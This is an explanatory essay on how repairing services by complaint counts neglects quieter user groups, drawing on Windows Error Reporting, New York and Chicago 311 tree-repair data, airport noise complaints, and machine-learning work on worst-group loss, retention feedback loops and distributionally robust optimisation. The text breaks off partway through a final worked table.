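# How feedback-driven improvement neglects quieter user groups

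## How user feedback decides what gets repaired

Feedback-driven improvement means choosing what to fix in a service based on users' complaints, ratings, crash reports and repair requests. City governments use it to decide where to send road crews, and software firms use it to decide which bugs to fix. AI companies use it to retrain chatbots, often through a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score a system's answers. The weakness of this approach is that operators see only the failures that get reported. Some users report nearly everything and others almost nothing, and a fault that ruins the service for a small group can draw fewer reports than a nuisance that affects a large one.

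A user group is quiet if it files few reports relative to the number of failures it experiences, whatever the group's size. A minority group makes up a small share of users, and it may be quiet or extremely loud.

### The repair loop

*Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes Windows Error Reporting, a system Microsoft has run since 1999 that covers the whole process from failure to repair. When a program crashes, the user sees a prompt for permission to send a report, with "no" as the default answer. If the user agrees, Microsoft's servers receive a short label, built from the program's name and the place in the code where it failed, and add one to that label's count. Reports with the same label form a "bucket", which ideally holds every report that one bug causes and no others.

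Programmers cannot fix everything, so they sort the buckets of error reports by size and start with the largest, according to a later version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large*. After releasing a fix, they check the counts again to see whether the old bucket shrinks and whether new ones grow. In 2009, every Microsoft product team also required a significant drop in reports before release, as Glerum and colleagues note. A user who never sends a report therefore has no influence on which bugs programmers work on or on the decision to ship.

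The grouping step can hide a fault even when people report it. A Microsoft developer blog post (2020) describes "bucket spray", which happens when the labels are too specific. A problem that occurs tens of thousands of times a day splits into tens of thousands of buckets with one report in each, and no bucket grows large enough to trigger a bug filing. Complaints in plain words presumably run the same risk if the people in one group describe the same fault in many different ways.

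In AI, the same loop now runs with much less human work. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that revise themselves from experience. It divides the process into diagnosing limitations, generating candidate changes, evaluating them and implementing the ones that pass. The risks it lists include diagnostic feedback that overrepresents one stakeholder or omits some groups, and aggregate evaluation scores that hide a particular group's losses.

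### What a complaint count contains

For a group *g*, the number of complaints is a product of three quantities:

$$C_g = n_g \times e_g \times p_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of users in the group, $e_g$ is the failure rate (the share of users the system fails), and $p_g$ is the reporting rate (the probability that someone reports a failure). An operator who sees $C_g$ rise cannot tell from the count alone whether the service got worse or users became more likely to complain. To distinguish the two, the operator needs a record of failures that does not depend on complaints, and operators seldom have one.

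*Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) measures how often fraud victims complain, using nine legal cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had the offending company's customer database. Raval divided the number of complainants in the complaint files by the number of victims in the database. The reporting rate ranged from 0.35 to about 144 complaints per 1,000 victims, a factor of roughly 400. Much of that variation seems to be related to how much victims lost. In the five cases with average losses of around $30 to $110, at most 7 in 1,000 victims complained, compared with at least 28 in 1,000 in the four cases with average losses of $500 or more.

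How often people report a problem depends partly on the problem. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* reports that 43% of people who paid for an item that never came complained to the seller or manufacturer, compared with 6% of those who fell for a fake computer repair. Reporting also depends on the group. Raval compared postcode areas, holding income, education and other characteristics fixed, and found that complaints relative to victims fell by 61% as the Black share of residents rose from 0 to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the Hispanic share. These figures describe areas, not individuals, and the effect of the Black share was statistically clear in six of the nine cases.

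The gap did not close even when victims had lost thousands of dollars and had every reason to find out where to complain, so it probably isn't explained by people in these areas not knowing where to go. Raval leans towards lower social trust as the explanation, though the evidence for that is more indirect. Making complaints easier to file does not obviously narrow the gap either. In *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*, Grosz and Raval (2025) found that complaints rose 28% when the FTC redesigned its complaint website, and that the increase differed relatively little across demographic groups. If every group's complaints rise by about 28%, the ranking of their problems does not change.

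### Two groups and two faults

Suppose a service has 10,000 users. Group A has 9,000 of them, and fault X affects 4% of the group, or 360 people. Of those, 5% complain, so the operator receives 18 complaints. Group B has the other 1,000 users. Fault Y affects 50% of them, or 500 people, but only 1% of those complain, so the operator receives five complaints. The example assumes that the operator can afford only one repair, that both repairs cost the same and work completely, that the two faults are equally bad for each person affected, and that nobody complains twice.

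If the operator ranks problems by complaints, it will repair X first, because X drew 18 complaints and Y drew 5. Even if Y affected every member of group B, the operator would get only ten complaints about it, so X would still come first.

The operator could instead rank repairs by how much they lower the error itself, and there are two common ways of adding the error up. Average loss is the error averaged over all users, so that each group counts in proportion to its size. Worst-group loss is the average error within the group that the system serves worst. With $N$ for the total number of users:

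$$L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\, e_g \qquad\qquad L_{\text{worst}} = \max_g e_g$$

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, apply the same two measures to machine learning, where training usually minimises average loss. Their recurring example is a speech recogniser that has high overall accuracy but high error on minority accents, so it does well on only one of the measures.

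The table gives both losses after each possible repair, first with Y at 50% and then with Y at 30%.

| Repair | Average loss (Y at 50%) | Worst-group loss (Y at 50%) | Average loss (Y at 30%) | Worst-group loss (Y at 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 50% | 6.6% | 30% |
| Fix X | 5.0% | 50% | 3.0% | 30% |
| Fix Y | 3.6% | 4% | 3.6% | 4% |

With Y at 50%, Y ranks first on both measures, so the complaint ranking is wrong. The error comes from reporting bias, because the two groups report equal failures at different rates. Dividing each group's complaints by its reporting rate corrects for this. The 18 complaints become 360 and the 5 become 500, which puts Y first. Raval does this for real complaints by giving more weight to areas that complain less, and finds that majority-Black areas need about double the weight of the median area. In the raw national figures for 2015, heavily Black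 communities complained only slightly more than communities with few Black residents, but after the weighting their implied rate of victimisation was more than three times as high.

Such a correction needs an outside estimate of the reporting rate, and it magnifies random variation in the number of complaints. Five complaints could easily have been three in another month. At a 1% reporting rate, the estimate would then be 300 failures instead of 500, and X would rank first again.

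If fault Y hits only 30% of group B, it affects 300 people, fewer than the 360 affected by X, so an operator minimizing average loss now repairs X instead. The choice switches at 36%, where both faults affect 360 people. Better surveys or corrections for reporting bias would not help, because even an operator who knows about every failure would leave 30% of group B with a broken service. Average loss weights each group by its size, so cutting B's failure rate by ten percentage points lowers the average by one point, while the same cut in A lowers it by nine. The operator would repair Y only under a different objective, such as worst-group loss.

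Reporting bias is a factual error that nobody has a reason to want. Weighting by size is harder to call an error. Fixing Y leaves 360 people with a failing service, while fixing X would leave 300, so anyone who chooses Y has to justify the extra 60. Hashimoto and colleagues appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle is to maximize the welfare of the worst-off group. This principle gives awkward results in extreme cases. If a group of ten users has a 60% failure rate, minimizing worst-group loss would put its six failures ahead of the 360 in group A. The result also depends on how users are divided into groups, a choice that average loss doesn't require.

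### Loud majorities and vocal minorities

In the example, the loudest group is also the largest, but that isn't always the case. *Role of General Users in the Lifecycle of Scientific Software* (2026) describes CASA, a software package for astronomers whose general users are a silent majority, less vocal than the institutions, experts and power users who also have a stake in it. The paper's remedies are usage statistics and crash reports, which require no effort from users, and surveys and review panels, which are used to seek out users' opinions.

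The extreme cases involve airport noise. In 2022 one resident filed 23,431 complaints about Dublin Airport, about 64 a day and 90% of the airport's total, according to The Independent's *Local resident files 23,500 complaints about Dublin airport in just one year*. McCárthaigh's *One person submitted over 7,000 Dublin Airport noise complaints in one month* reports that the total had reached 70,939 by 2024, and that the airport's operator attributed nine in ten of them to "serial complainants". In Hamburg, complaints rose while the number of people complaining fell. *Mehr Beschwerden von weniger Menschen* (2026) gives about 24,500 complaints from some 1,300 people for 2024 and over 27,000 from 967 people for 2025, a rise from about 19 complaints per person to about 28.

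The formula above assumes one report per failed user, so these cases require another factor, the number of reports per reporter. Computers also send repeat reports, and a single one sent Microsoft 27,000 error reports during a malware outbreak in 2007. Counting people or computers instead of reports removes the distortion, but it does not show that the most frequent reporters are wrong. James Humphreys, a councillor quoted in *Fury grows over Dublin Airport noise as complaints soar* (Conlon, 2025), called the label "serial complainers" a disrespectful attempt to discredit legitimate concerns. He has a point, since each complaint may well correspond to a real aircraft over a real house. The persistent complainant may also be reporting a problem shared by a quiet group, the neighbours who hear the same aircraft and don't complain.

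### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of what dissatisfied people do. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to get the thing improved (voice). Voice carries more information because a complaint, unlike a departure, usually includes a reason. The two also interfere with each other. In Hirschman's example of a declining state school, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools. The school can see that pupils are leaving, but it has lost the parents who could have explained what was wrong.

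A repair process that relies on complaints can't distinguish users who leave from users who are satisfied, because neither file reports. Each departure also lowers $n_g$, so the group's later failures count for less even in an accurate average. A system that retrains on its remaining users may then serve the group even worse. Critics of Hirschman have added that dissatisfied people may also stay and say nothing, out of loyalty or because they have nowhere else to go, so their dissatisfaction isn't recorded either.

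How much feedback an operator receives depends partly on how easy it is to give. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025), a paper on how a software company gathers opinions, reports that a button users must find and click typically brings in less feedback than a dialog that opens by itself while they work, and that users often find the dialog annoying. The operator therefore influences the reporting rate by choosing how to ask for feedback.

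### The case for fixing the commonest complaint first

It is still reasonable to fix the most-reported bugs first. Reports take little effort to collect, and they come from real use, so they include faults that no tester thought of. Programmers fixed about 5,000 bugs in Windows Vista that extensive code checks had missed but error reports from trial versions revealed. A few bugs also tend to cause a large share of the reports. According to *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, the top 20 bugs accounted for 30% to 50% of all reports for programs in an internal trial of Microsoft Office 2010 with 9,000 users. Within three weeks, the team had fixed bugs responsible for more than 22% of the reports. Fixing the most-reported bugs first means, in the paper's words, "helping the most users per unit of work".

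Microsoft's engineers saw the method as a defence against loud customers. They write that before it existed, priorities among millions of users were "arbitrary and ad hoc". An automatic report takes one click, so sending one depends far less on confidence, free time or trust than writing a letter does. The list also corrects itself to some extent, because rarer bugs move up once the most common ones are fixed.

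The argument holds when people who meet a failure are about equally likely to report it, each person or machine counts once, and the faults do similar harm and cost about the same to fix. The budget must also cover faults far enough down the list. If every release adds new common bugs and the money always runs out at the twentieth, the fault in two-hundredth place is never fixed. Crash reporting comes closer to these conditions than most kinds of feedback, but users can refuse permission, and Glerum and colleagues mention that company administrators can switch reporting off or force it on for a whole workplace. Crash reporting also depends on the computer detecting the failure, so it misses cases such as a speech recogniser mishearing an accent without crashing.

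If an operator knows how common a group is, the same reports can reveal a fault that affects only that group. Microsoft once received many reports of crashes in a part of Windows that records system events, but the crash data did not show the cause. Programmers then noticed that 96% of the affected computers were running a device driver from one outside company, although all other kinds of reports suggested that the share of all computers running it was well below 96%. They contacted the company, which found a memory bug in its code.

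## City repair requests in New York and Chicago

A computer detects when a Windows program crashes, but New York usually learns of a branch hanging over a pavement in Queens only when somebody reports it. The city set up 311, a non-emergency line for such problems, in 2003, according to Amsterdam News' *Data reveals top reasons why New Yorkers call 311* (2025). People phone, text or use an app to report potholes, rats or dangerous trees, and the system passes each request to the agency in charge. It received about 2.7 million requests in 2021, according to Nikhil Garg, who studies how city agencies handle them.

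The Department of Parks and Recreation handles street trees, and its forestry unit receives 70,000 to 100,000 reports a year. Foresters inspect about 65% of them, and about half of the inspections lead to a work order, which sends out a crew. The department prioritises hazards, incidents with several reports and incidents reported early. Neighbourhoods that report late or rarely therefore wait longer, even if no official favours any of them.

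A neighbourhood may file few repair requests because it has few problems or because its residents report fewer of them. Suppose that fallen branches lie on the ground for 30 days. In one neighbourhood, 100 branches fall in a year, and each draws a report every 10 days on average. In another, 150 fall, and each draws a report every 30 days. If reports arrive at random, the city hears of about 95 branches in each neighbourhood. According to the Amsterdam News, the New York state comptroller has a dashboard that maps complaint volume as a measure of demand for services. The two neighbourhoods would look alike on such a map. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, note that without further assumptions nobody can distinguish an event that went unreported from one that never happened.

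A rising number of requests is just as ambiguous. In the six months after a city clean-up programme called Clean Sweep, people near the properties it treated were 9% more likely to file 311 requests and 42% more likely to call the police about drug crime than people near similar untreated properties, according to Vital City's *Revealing Hidden Signals in City Hotline Data*. The Bloomberg Harvard City Leadership Initiative's *When Residents Report* (2025) advises city leaders to treat reporting partly as a sign of trust in local government. If reporting does partly reflect trust, complaints can rise while a neighbourhood improves.

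### Estimating the reporting rate from duplicates

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) separates the two explanations using only the reports themselves. The idea comes from ecology, where researchers use repeat sightings of known species to estimate how many species they have missed. The first report of a fallen branch establishes that the branch exists, so any later reports of it show how quickly people report a branch that is known to be there.

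The reporting rate here is a speed, the number of reports per day for an existing incident, written $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues assume that reports arrive as a Poisson process, which means that they come independently of each other and at a constant average rate while the incident is open. If the city watches incident *i* for $d_i$ days after its first report, the probability of $m$ duplicates is

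$$P(M_i = m) = \frac{(\lambda d_i)^m}{m!}\, e^{-\lambda d_i}$$

and the best single estimate of the rate is the total number of duplicates divided by the total time watched:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\sum_i M_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

If two neighbourhoods each have 100 incidents observed for 20 days, each neighbourhood has 2,000 incident-days. A total of 200 duplicate reports in the first would be a rate of one per incident every 10 days, and 67 in the second would be about one per incident every 30 days.

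The reporting delay can be estimated from the reporting rate because, in a Poisson process, the chance of a report tomorrow doesn't depend on how long the incident has already been open. The average wait for the first report, which nobody can observe, therefore equals the average gap between later reports, which the city can observe. Both are $1/\lambda$. The city learns of a problem after an average of 10 days in the first neighbourhood and 30 in the second. If crews then take five days in both places, the city's records show equal service, but residents wait an average of 15 days in the first and 35 in the second.

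The observation window opens at the first report and closes at the inspection, at the work order or after 100 days, whichever comes first. The 100-day limit is there because a community group may clear a branch without telling the city, and counting days when there is nothing left to report would make residents look quieter than they are.

The closing time may depend on reports already received but not on reports still to come. The estimate therefore stays valid if the department hurries to a branch that five people have reported. But if the window always closed just before the second report, it would contain no duplicates however vocal the neighbourhood was. Liu and colleagues simulated a city with a true rate of two reports per day. A valid closing time gave estimates of about 2.0, while closing the window at the last report gave about 8.6 to 9.0. Counting reported incidents gave estimates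 from 1.2 to 6.0, depending on how many incidents occurred.

A separate estimate for every kind of incident in every neighbourhood would rest on very few reports, so Liu and colleagues fit a regression:

$$\lambda = \exp(\alpha + \beta^{\top} x)$$

Here $x$ contains the incident's characteristics, such as its category, the inspector's risk score, the condition and size of the tree, and the location. Each characteristic multiplies the rate by some factor. For the finest map, the model has a separate coefficient for each of more than 2,000 census tracts, small areas with a few thousand residents each, and assumes that a tract's coefficient lies near the average of its neighbours' coefficients. This spatial smoothing makes the estimates for tracts with few incidents more stable. But it also makes a tract whose residents report less often than those around it harder to identify, because it pulls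 the tract's estimate towards those of its neighbours.

One more adjustment matters a great deal. Most incidents in the data never draw a second report, and a Poisson process would not produce so many incidents like this. The main model therefore includes a share of incidents, estimated at 66%, that can only ever draw one report. A resident's request to prune the tree outside their own house might be one of these.

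### Delays in New York and Chicago

The New York data contain 223,416 requests about street trees from June 2017 to June 2020. The department marks duplicates only for incidents it inspects, so Liu and colleagues dropped the 37% of requests that led to no inspection. After further cleaning, they had 81,638 incidents. The table gives the estimated average time before the first report for trees of average size.

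| Incident | Condition of tree | Risk score (0 to 12) | Days in Manhattan | Days in Queens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Poor | 12 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Illegal damage to a tree | Poor | 9 | 15.9 | 30.7 |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem | Fair | 5 | 111.3 | 221.2 |

People report hazards about 3.3 times as fast as illegal tree damage, other things being equal. One would hope for this difference, and it suggests that the method measures something real. People take longest to report root problems, probably because they are often underground. The gaps between places are wider at the census-tract level, where people report incidents in downtown Manhattan about three times as fast as similar ones in Queens.

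Richer, whiter and more densely populated tracts report faster. An increase of one standard deviation in the white share of residents is associated with a reporting rate about 6% higher. The rate is 8% higher for the same increase in population density, about 5% higher for income per person, and about 4% lower for the Black share. These associations are modest compared with the threefold gap between places, and hard to separate from each other. A larger share of college graduates is associated with faster reporting when it is the only social characteristic in the model, but with slower reporting once income, race, age and renting are included. A larger Hispanic share is associated with slightly faster reporting of tree problems, but Raval found that it was associated with fewer complaints from fraud victims, so whether a group underreports seems to depend on the type of problem and who receives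 the report.

A branch on a busy street has more passers-by to report it, so reports may come in slowly from less dense tracts because fewer people walk past. The associations with race and income mostly remain when the model controls for density. Residents face the delay whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause, since a publicity campaign can't increase foot traffic.

The Chicago data contain 949,352 requests made to the city's transport and water departments from March 2019 to July 2022. As in New York, people reported urgent problems fastest, open fire hydrants above all, and reporting speed varied widely between places. Population density and the Black share of the population were associated with reporting speed in the same direction as in New York, but some of the other social characteristics were not.

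Liu and colleagues then added the department's own delays to the estimated reporting delays. For the highest-risk incidents, the median time from occurrence to repair was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. A typical incident in Manhattan was already fixed by the time anyone in another borough would have reported a similar one. In the Bronx, though, residents reported quickly but the city was slow to act. Speeding up inspections and repairs would bring the Bronx, Queens and Staten Island close to Brooklyn, but no borough could match Manhattan without faster reporting or inspections that don't wait for a report.

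Based on the estimates, the department could rank incidents by when they probably occurred instead of when people reported them. It could also assign more inspectors to areas where reports come late, or send them to patrol areas where people report little. Liu and colleagues write that the department is "actively considering" these changes.

### How far to trust the estimates

Tropical Storm Isaias provided an unusually good test of the delay estimates because it caused most of its damage within a few hours, so the true reporting delays were roughly known. It hit New York on 4 August 2020, and the department received 15,266 requests that day, against a usual 200 or so. When Liu and colleagues sorted incidents into 30 bins by predicted delay, the bin averages had a correlation of 0.88 with the true delays. For single incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The estimates are therefore good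 enough for moving inspectors between areas, but they are weak evidence of how long any particular branch has been on the ground.

The gap between Manhattan and Queens is less secure than the table suggests, because it depends on the main model treating 66% of incidents as unable to draw a duplicate report. Liu and colleagues also fitted a plain Poisson model without this assumption, and its coefficients give about 12 days in both boroughs for the most dangerous hazards, instead of 2.2 in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. Manhattan has the fewest reports per incident of any borough, 1.12 against 1.31 in Queens, but inspectors also arrive soonest there, which leaves little time for duplicates. The main model treats many of Manhattan's single-report incidents as unable to draw another report, and its high reporting rate for the borough seems to come from the few duplicates that arrived quickly.

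The main model matches the number of incidents with no duplicates much better, and the gap stays between 1.7-fold and 2.1-fold when the window's limit changes from 30 to 200 days. Letting the single-report share vary by type of incident also makes little difference. Letting that share vary by borough would be a more informative check.

That share also matters because a city can discourage duplicates. Officials sometimes mark a site to show that it has been reported, and an app might show that a request is already open. The model can account for this if it happens equally everywhere, but if it happens mostly in neighbourhoods where people use the app, those neighbourhoods will look quieter than they are.

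Incidents that nobody reports are harder to account for, because the method can estimate their number only by assuming that they resemble reported incidents of the same type. Suppose half the fallen branches in a district are on a busy street, where each draws a report every 10 days on average, and half are in a back lane, where each draws one every 100 days. If every branch lies there for 30 days, the city hears about 95% of those on the street and 26% of those in the lane. The records then contain nearly four street branches for every lane branch, so the district's estimated reporting rate is too high. A group whose problems are never reported contributes nothing to the estimate.

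Severity could also explain part of the difference between places. If the hazards in Queens are milder in ways that neither the category nor the inspector's score records, slower reporting there may be sensible. The scores are fairly coarse. In later work with the department, Liu and Garg found that average scores differed less between categories than staff thought the risks did.

Duplicate reports are useful only if they come from different people. As at Dublin Airport, a few people file most of the aircraft noise complaints in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received 26,390 noise complaints and inquiries from 6,947 people in 2025, according to its *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns*. The FAA attributed 16,291 of these, or 62%, to 168 repeat complainants. One person in Denton, Texas, filed 3,387, about nine a day, while people outside the group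 of 168 filed an average of about 1.5 each. If tree reports followed that pattern, the estimated rate would mostly measure how persistently a few people called. Liu and colleagues therefore used anonymised names, phone numbers and email addresses to remove repeat calls from the same person about the same incident. The results barely changed when they also treated all anonymous callers about an incident as one person.

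The method doesn't work well for problems inside people's homes, because the possible reporters are few and likely to talk to each other. Many complaints are about such problems. Boxer, Hong and colleagues found in *Estimating reporting bias in 311 complaint data* that heating and hot water faults made up 35.9% of New York's 311 complaints, more than any other category. Most building inspections in the city follow a complaint, so a tenant who doesn't call is unlikely to get an inspection.

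### Response-time targets

Even if reporting were equal, the city would still have to decide whose problems to fix first. In *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, Liu and Garg (2024) study cities' published response-time targets, such as 8 days for illegal tree damage. New York's parks department has a 14-day target for hazards but generally inspects them sooner than illegal tree damage, so the targets don't reflect its actual priorities.

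Liu and Garg replayed the 75,076 inspection requests of 2019 in a simulation and searched for better ways to divide inspectors between boroughs and types of incident. For each type *k* in borough *b*, they gave a request the cost

$$\text{Cost}_{k,b} = r_k\left[\pi_{k,b}\, z_{k,b} + 100\,(1 - \pi_{k,b})\right]$$

where $r_k$ is the urgency of the type, $\pi_{k,b}$ the share of requests that inspectors reach, and $z_{k,b}$ the median delay in days. A request that never gets an inspection counts as a delay of 100 days. The efficiency measure adds up the cost of all requests, so boroughs count in proportion to their requests, much as groups do in average loss. The equity measure takes the gap between the worst-served and best-served borough for each type and adds up the gaps.

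The two aims conflicted only slightly. The most efficient policy lowered the total cost by 20% and the gap by 17% compared with what the city actually did. A balanced policy lowered the cost by 19% and the gap by 55%, and it still beat the city's record on both measures when Liu and Garg tested it on requests from 2022. Pooling all inspectors in one citywide team, a change the department is partly making, improved efficiency by only about another 5%.

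A city can shrink the gap in the equity measure by slowing down service in the borough it serves best, a weakness that worst-group loss doesn't share. That was not the main effect in this simulation, since even the most equitable policy lowered the total cost by about 10%. A more serious limitation is that waiting time is counted only from the first report. The most equitable policy raises Brooklyn's share of inspectors from 29.5% to 34.2% and cuts that of Queens from 39.6% to 35.4%, although the duplicate estimates suggest that residents of both boroughs report slowly. A split that is fair when measured from the first report can therefore take inspectors away from people who have already waited longer. Liu and Garg note that a city could add estimated reporting delays to the waiting time if it wanted to equalise the whole wait.

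### Scheduled inspections

The most direct remedy is to look for problems without waiting for a complaint. In New York, inspectors already rate every street from 1 to 10 about once a year and check some areas for rats block by block. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined about 1.04 million inspection ratings, covering five types of problem, with 9.6 million 311 reports covering 139 types in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*. They removed inspections triggered by a complaint, since these would have carried the reporting bias into the data meant to correct it. The rat records don't state the reason for a visit, so they kept only visits where inspectors had checked many other buildings in the same tract that week.

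Their model predicts the condition $r$ of each neighbourhood, using the fact that adjacent neighbourhoods tend to have similar problems. It then predicts whether anyone files a report:

$$P(\text{report}) = \sigma(a\,r + b^{\top}X)$$

$X$ describes the residents, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Where inspectors have measured $r$, the model can estimate how much more often residents of one neighbourhood report problems than residents of another in the same condition. It then applies these estimates to places without a rating.

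The predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with later inspection ratings, compared with 0.10 for a model that used only reports. When conditions were equally bad, neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates, more white residents and higher density reported more, which broadly agrees with the results of the duplicate method. Older neighbourhoods also reported more, but the tree data showed the opposite.

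The reports-only model was better only at predicting future reports, with a correlation of 0.54 against 0.24. A city that judged the two models by how well they forecast next month's complaints would choose the reports-only model, which is nearly useless for finding bad streets.

Residents' reports added information to the inspection ratings mainly where ratings were sparse and reports tracked real conditions, as they did for rats. Where the city has plenty of ratings, it can largely rely on them. Most types of problem have no scheduled inspections, and for those the model uses the average reporting behaviour for the five types that do. Balachandar and colleagues tested this approach on simulated ratings, in which they had made reporting behaviour similar across types. Only boiler inspections could show whether people who readily report rats are equally ready to report a broken boiler.

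## Services that lose the users they serve badly

Users of a speech recogniser or a chatbot can leave in a minute, whereas people in Queens who wait a month for a tree crew rarely move to another borough because of it. When users leave a service that retrains on their data, it learns from those who remain. As a group's members leave, the group's weight in the average loss shrinks, which can drive the group out even without any reporting bias.

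### The retention model

The standard model of this loop comes from Hashimoto and colleagues. In each round, people use the current version, some of them leave, new users arrive, and the operator refits the system to everyone now present. The size of group *g* follows

$$n_g^{(t+1)} = n_g^{(t)}\,\nu\big(L_g^{(t)}\big) + b_g$$

where $L_g$ is the group's average loss and $b_g$ is the number of new users it gains per round. The retention function $\nu$ gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. If every failure counts as a loss of 1, $L_g$ is simply the failure rate $e_g$.

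The simplest retention function is $\nu(L) = 1 - L$, so users leave in proportion to how often the system fails them. A group then settles at $b_g / L_g$ users, where departures equal arrivals. Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 users per round, and the system fails 10% of the first and 20% of the second. The first settles at 10,000 users and the second at 5,000. The worse-served group makes up half of all newcomers but only a third of the users.

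So far the failure rates have stayed fixed. If the operator refits the system to minimise average loss, the smaller group counts half as much as the larger one, and any compromise between them shifts towards the larger group. The smaller group's failure rate rises, more of its members leave, and the next refit gives it even less weight. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification.

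The model assumes that newcomers keep arriving at the same rate however badly the service has treated people like them, so a group can shrink to a tiny share of users but never disappears. In practice, a bad reputation would probably put some newcomers off, in which case the model understates how many users the service would lose.

### How an even start becomes uneven

Amplification can happen even when the groups start out the same size. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups each start with 1,000 users and gain 1,000 per round. Each user is a point on a plane, drawn from one of two Gaussian clusters, and the system sorts the points into two classes with a straight line. One line works well for both groups. Each group also has a line that works even better for it but is only 50% accurate for the other group, no better than guessing.

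At first, minimising average loss finds the shared line, and both groups get similar, high accuracy. Then chance leaves slightly fewer users in one cluster. The next fit tilts the line a little towards the larger cluster, which raises the smaller cluster's error rate, so more of its users leave and the line tilts further. In most runs, the losing group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, and after 500 rounds the group supplied almost none of the data. The group sizes can become this unequal because, under the retention rule, a group with no errors never loses anyone and grows by 1,000 every round, while a group with a 50% error rate levels off at 2,000.

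An even split lasts through such accidents only if it is stable. A mix of users is a fixed point if a system fitted to it reproduces the same mix in the next round, and it is stable if small disturbances die out. Suppose a service must choose one setting for everybody. Group A wants the setting to be 1, group B wants −1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the chosen setting and the one they want. The mean of the wanted settings gives the lowest average loss, so when the groups are equal the service chooses 0 and every user has a loss of 1. Let the fraction of users who stay be $\nu(L) = e^{-L}$, which is about 37% at this loss. If each group has 10,000 users and gains 6,321 per round, the new users replace those who leave.

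The even split is fair but unstable. Suppose group A happens to have 10,100 users and group B 9,900. The setting moves to 0.01, the losses become 0.98 and 1.02, and in the next round the groups have about 10,111 and 9,891 users. A's lead has grown from 200 to about 220, and at first it keeps growing by roughly 10% per round.

For *K* groups of equal size and equal loss, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the even split is unstable if

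$$\rho > \frac{K\,\big(1-\nu(L)\big)}{-\nu'(L)}$$

The left side, $\rho$, measures how strongly refitting trades one group's loss against another's. It is the largest eigenvalue of $G H^{-1} G^{\top}$, where $G$ contains the slope of each group's loss with respect to the system's parameters and $H$ is the curvature of the average loss. It is large when the groups' losses fall in opposite parameter directions and the average loss curves little along those directions. On the right, $1-\nu$ is the share of users who leave each round and $-\nu'$ is how sharply retention falls as loss rises. In the example, $\rho$ is 4 and the right side is about 3.4.

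The mix of users is therefore more stable when turnover is high, because newcomers keep arriving in fixed proportions, and less stable when users are more sensitive to loss. If 37% of users still stayed but retention reacted half as strongly to loss, the right side would double and the even split would be stable. With some objectives, no retention function can make the even split stable. For example, if the loss is the distance instead of its square, the best single setting is the median, which jumps to the larger group's preference as soon as that group leads by one user.

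### Training against the worst mixture

The obvious remedy is to minimise worst-group loss, but many services don't know which group a user belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains against the worst mixture of users within a set limit instead of the observed mixture. Let $P$ be the observed distribution of cases and $Q$ an alternative in which each case is $w$ times as common. The objective is

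$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)^2\big] \le r$$

where $\theta$ stands for the system's parameters and $\ell$ for the loss on a case. The quantity under the limit is the chi-squared divergence, and the mixtures that satisfy the limit form a "ball" of radius $r$ around $P$.

The radius depends on the smallest group the operator wants to protect. If a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the users, no case can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common in the group as in the whole population, so $w$ is at most 10 for a group of 10%. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore set $r = (1/\alpha - 1)^2$, which is 81 for this group. A radius of $1/\alpha - 1$, or 9, is enough, because $w$ averages 1 and never exceeds $1/\alpha$, so the average of $w^2$ is at most $1/\alpha$. With either radius, the ball contains the distribution of every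 group at least that large. The worst mixture in the ball therefore has a loss at least as high as that of the worst-served of these groups, and an operator who reduces that loss limits the loss of every such group without knowing which users belong to it.

Searching over all mixtures directly would be awkward, but the inner maximum has an equivalent "dual" form. With the constant that Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, derive, it is

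$$\min_{\eta}\ \Big\{ \sqrt{1+r}\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]} + \eta \Big\}$$

Here $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. Cases below the threshold don't affect training, and those above it count more the further they exceed it. The operator can train the system for several values of $\eta$ and keep the best, which requires only a small change to ordinary training.

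The earlier example of a service that can make only one repair shows both a strength and a limit of the method. Fault X affects 4% of the 9,000 users in group A, and fault Y affects 30% of the 1,000 users in group B. Repairing X would reduce average loss more, while repairing Y would reduce worst-group loss more. The table gives the DRO objective with a radius of 9, calculated in two ways.

| Repair | DRO, failures spread evenly within each group | DRO, each user fully served or fully failed |
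|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 81% |
| Fix X | 30% | 54% |
| Fix Y | 4% | 59% |

"Spread evenly" means, for instance, that a speech recogniser gets 30% of words wrong for everyone in group B and 4% for everyone in group A. The worst mixture then consists entirely of group B, and DRO gives the same result as worst-group loss. This depends on the radius, since at a radius of 1 the worst mixture would be only 40% group B.

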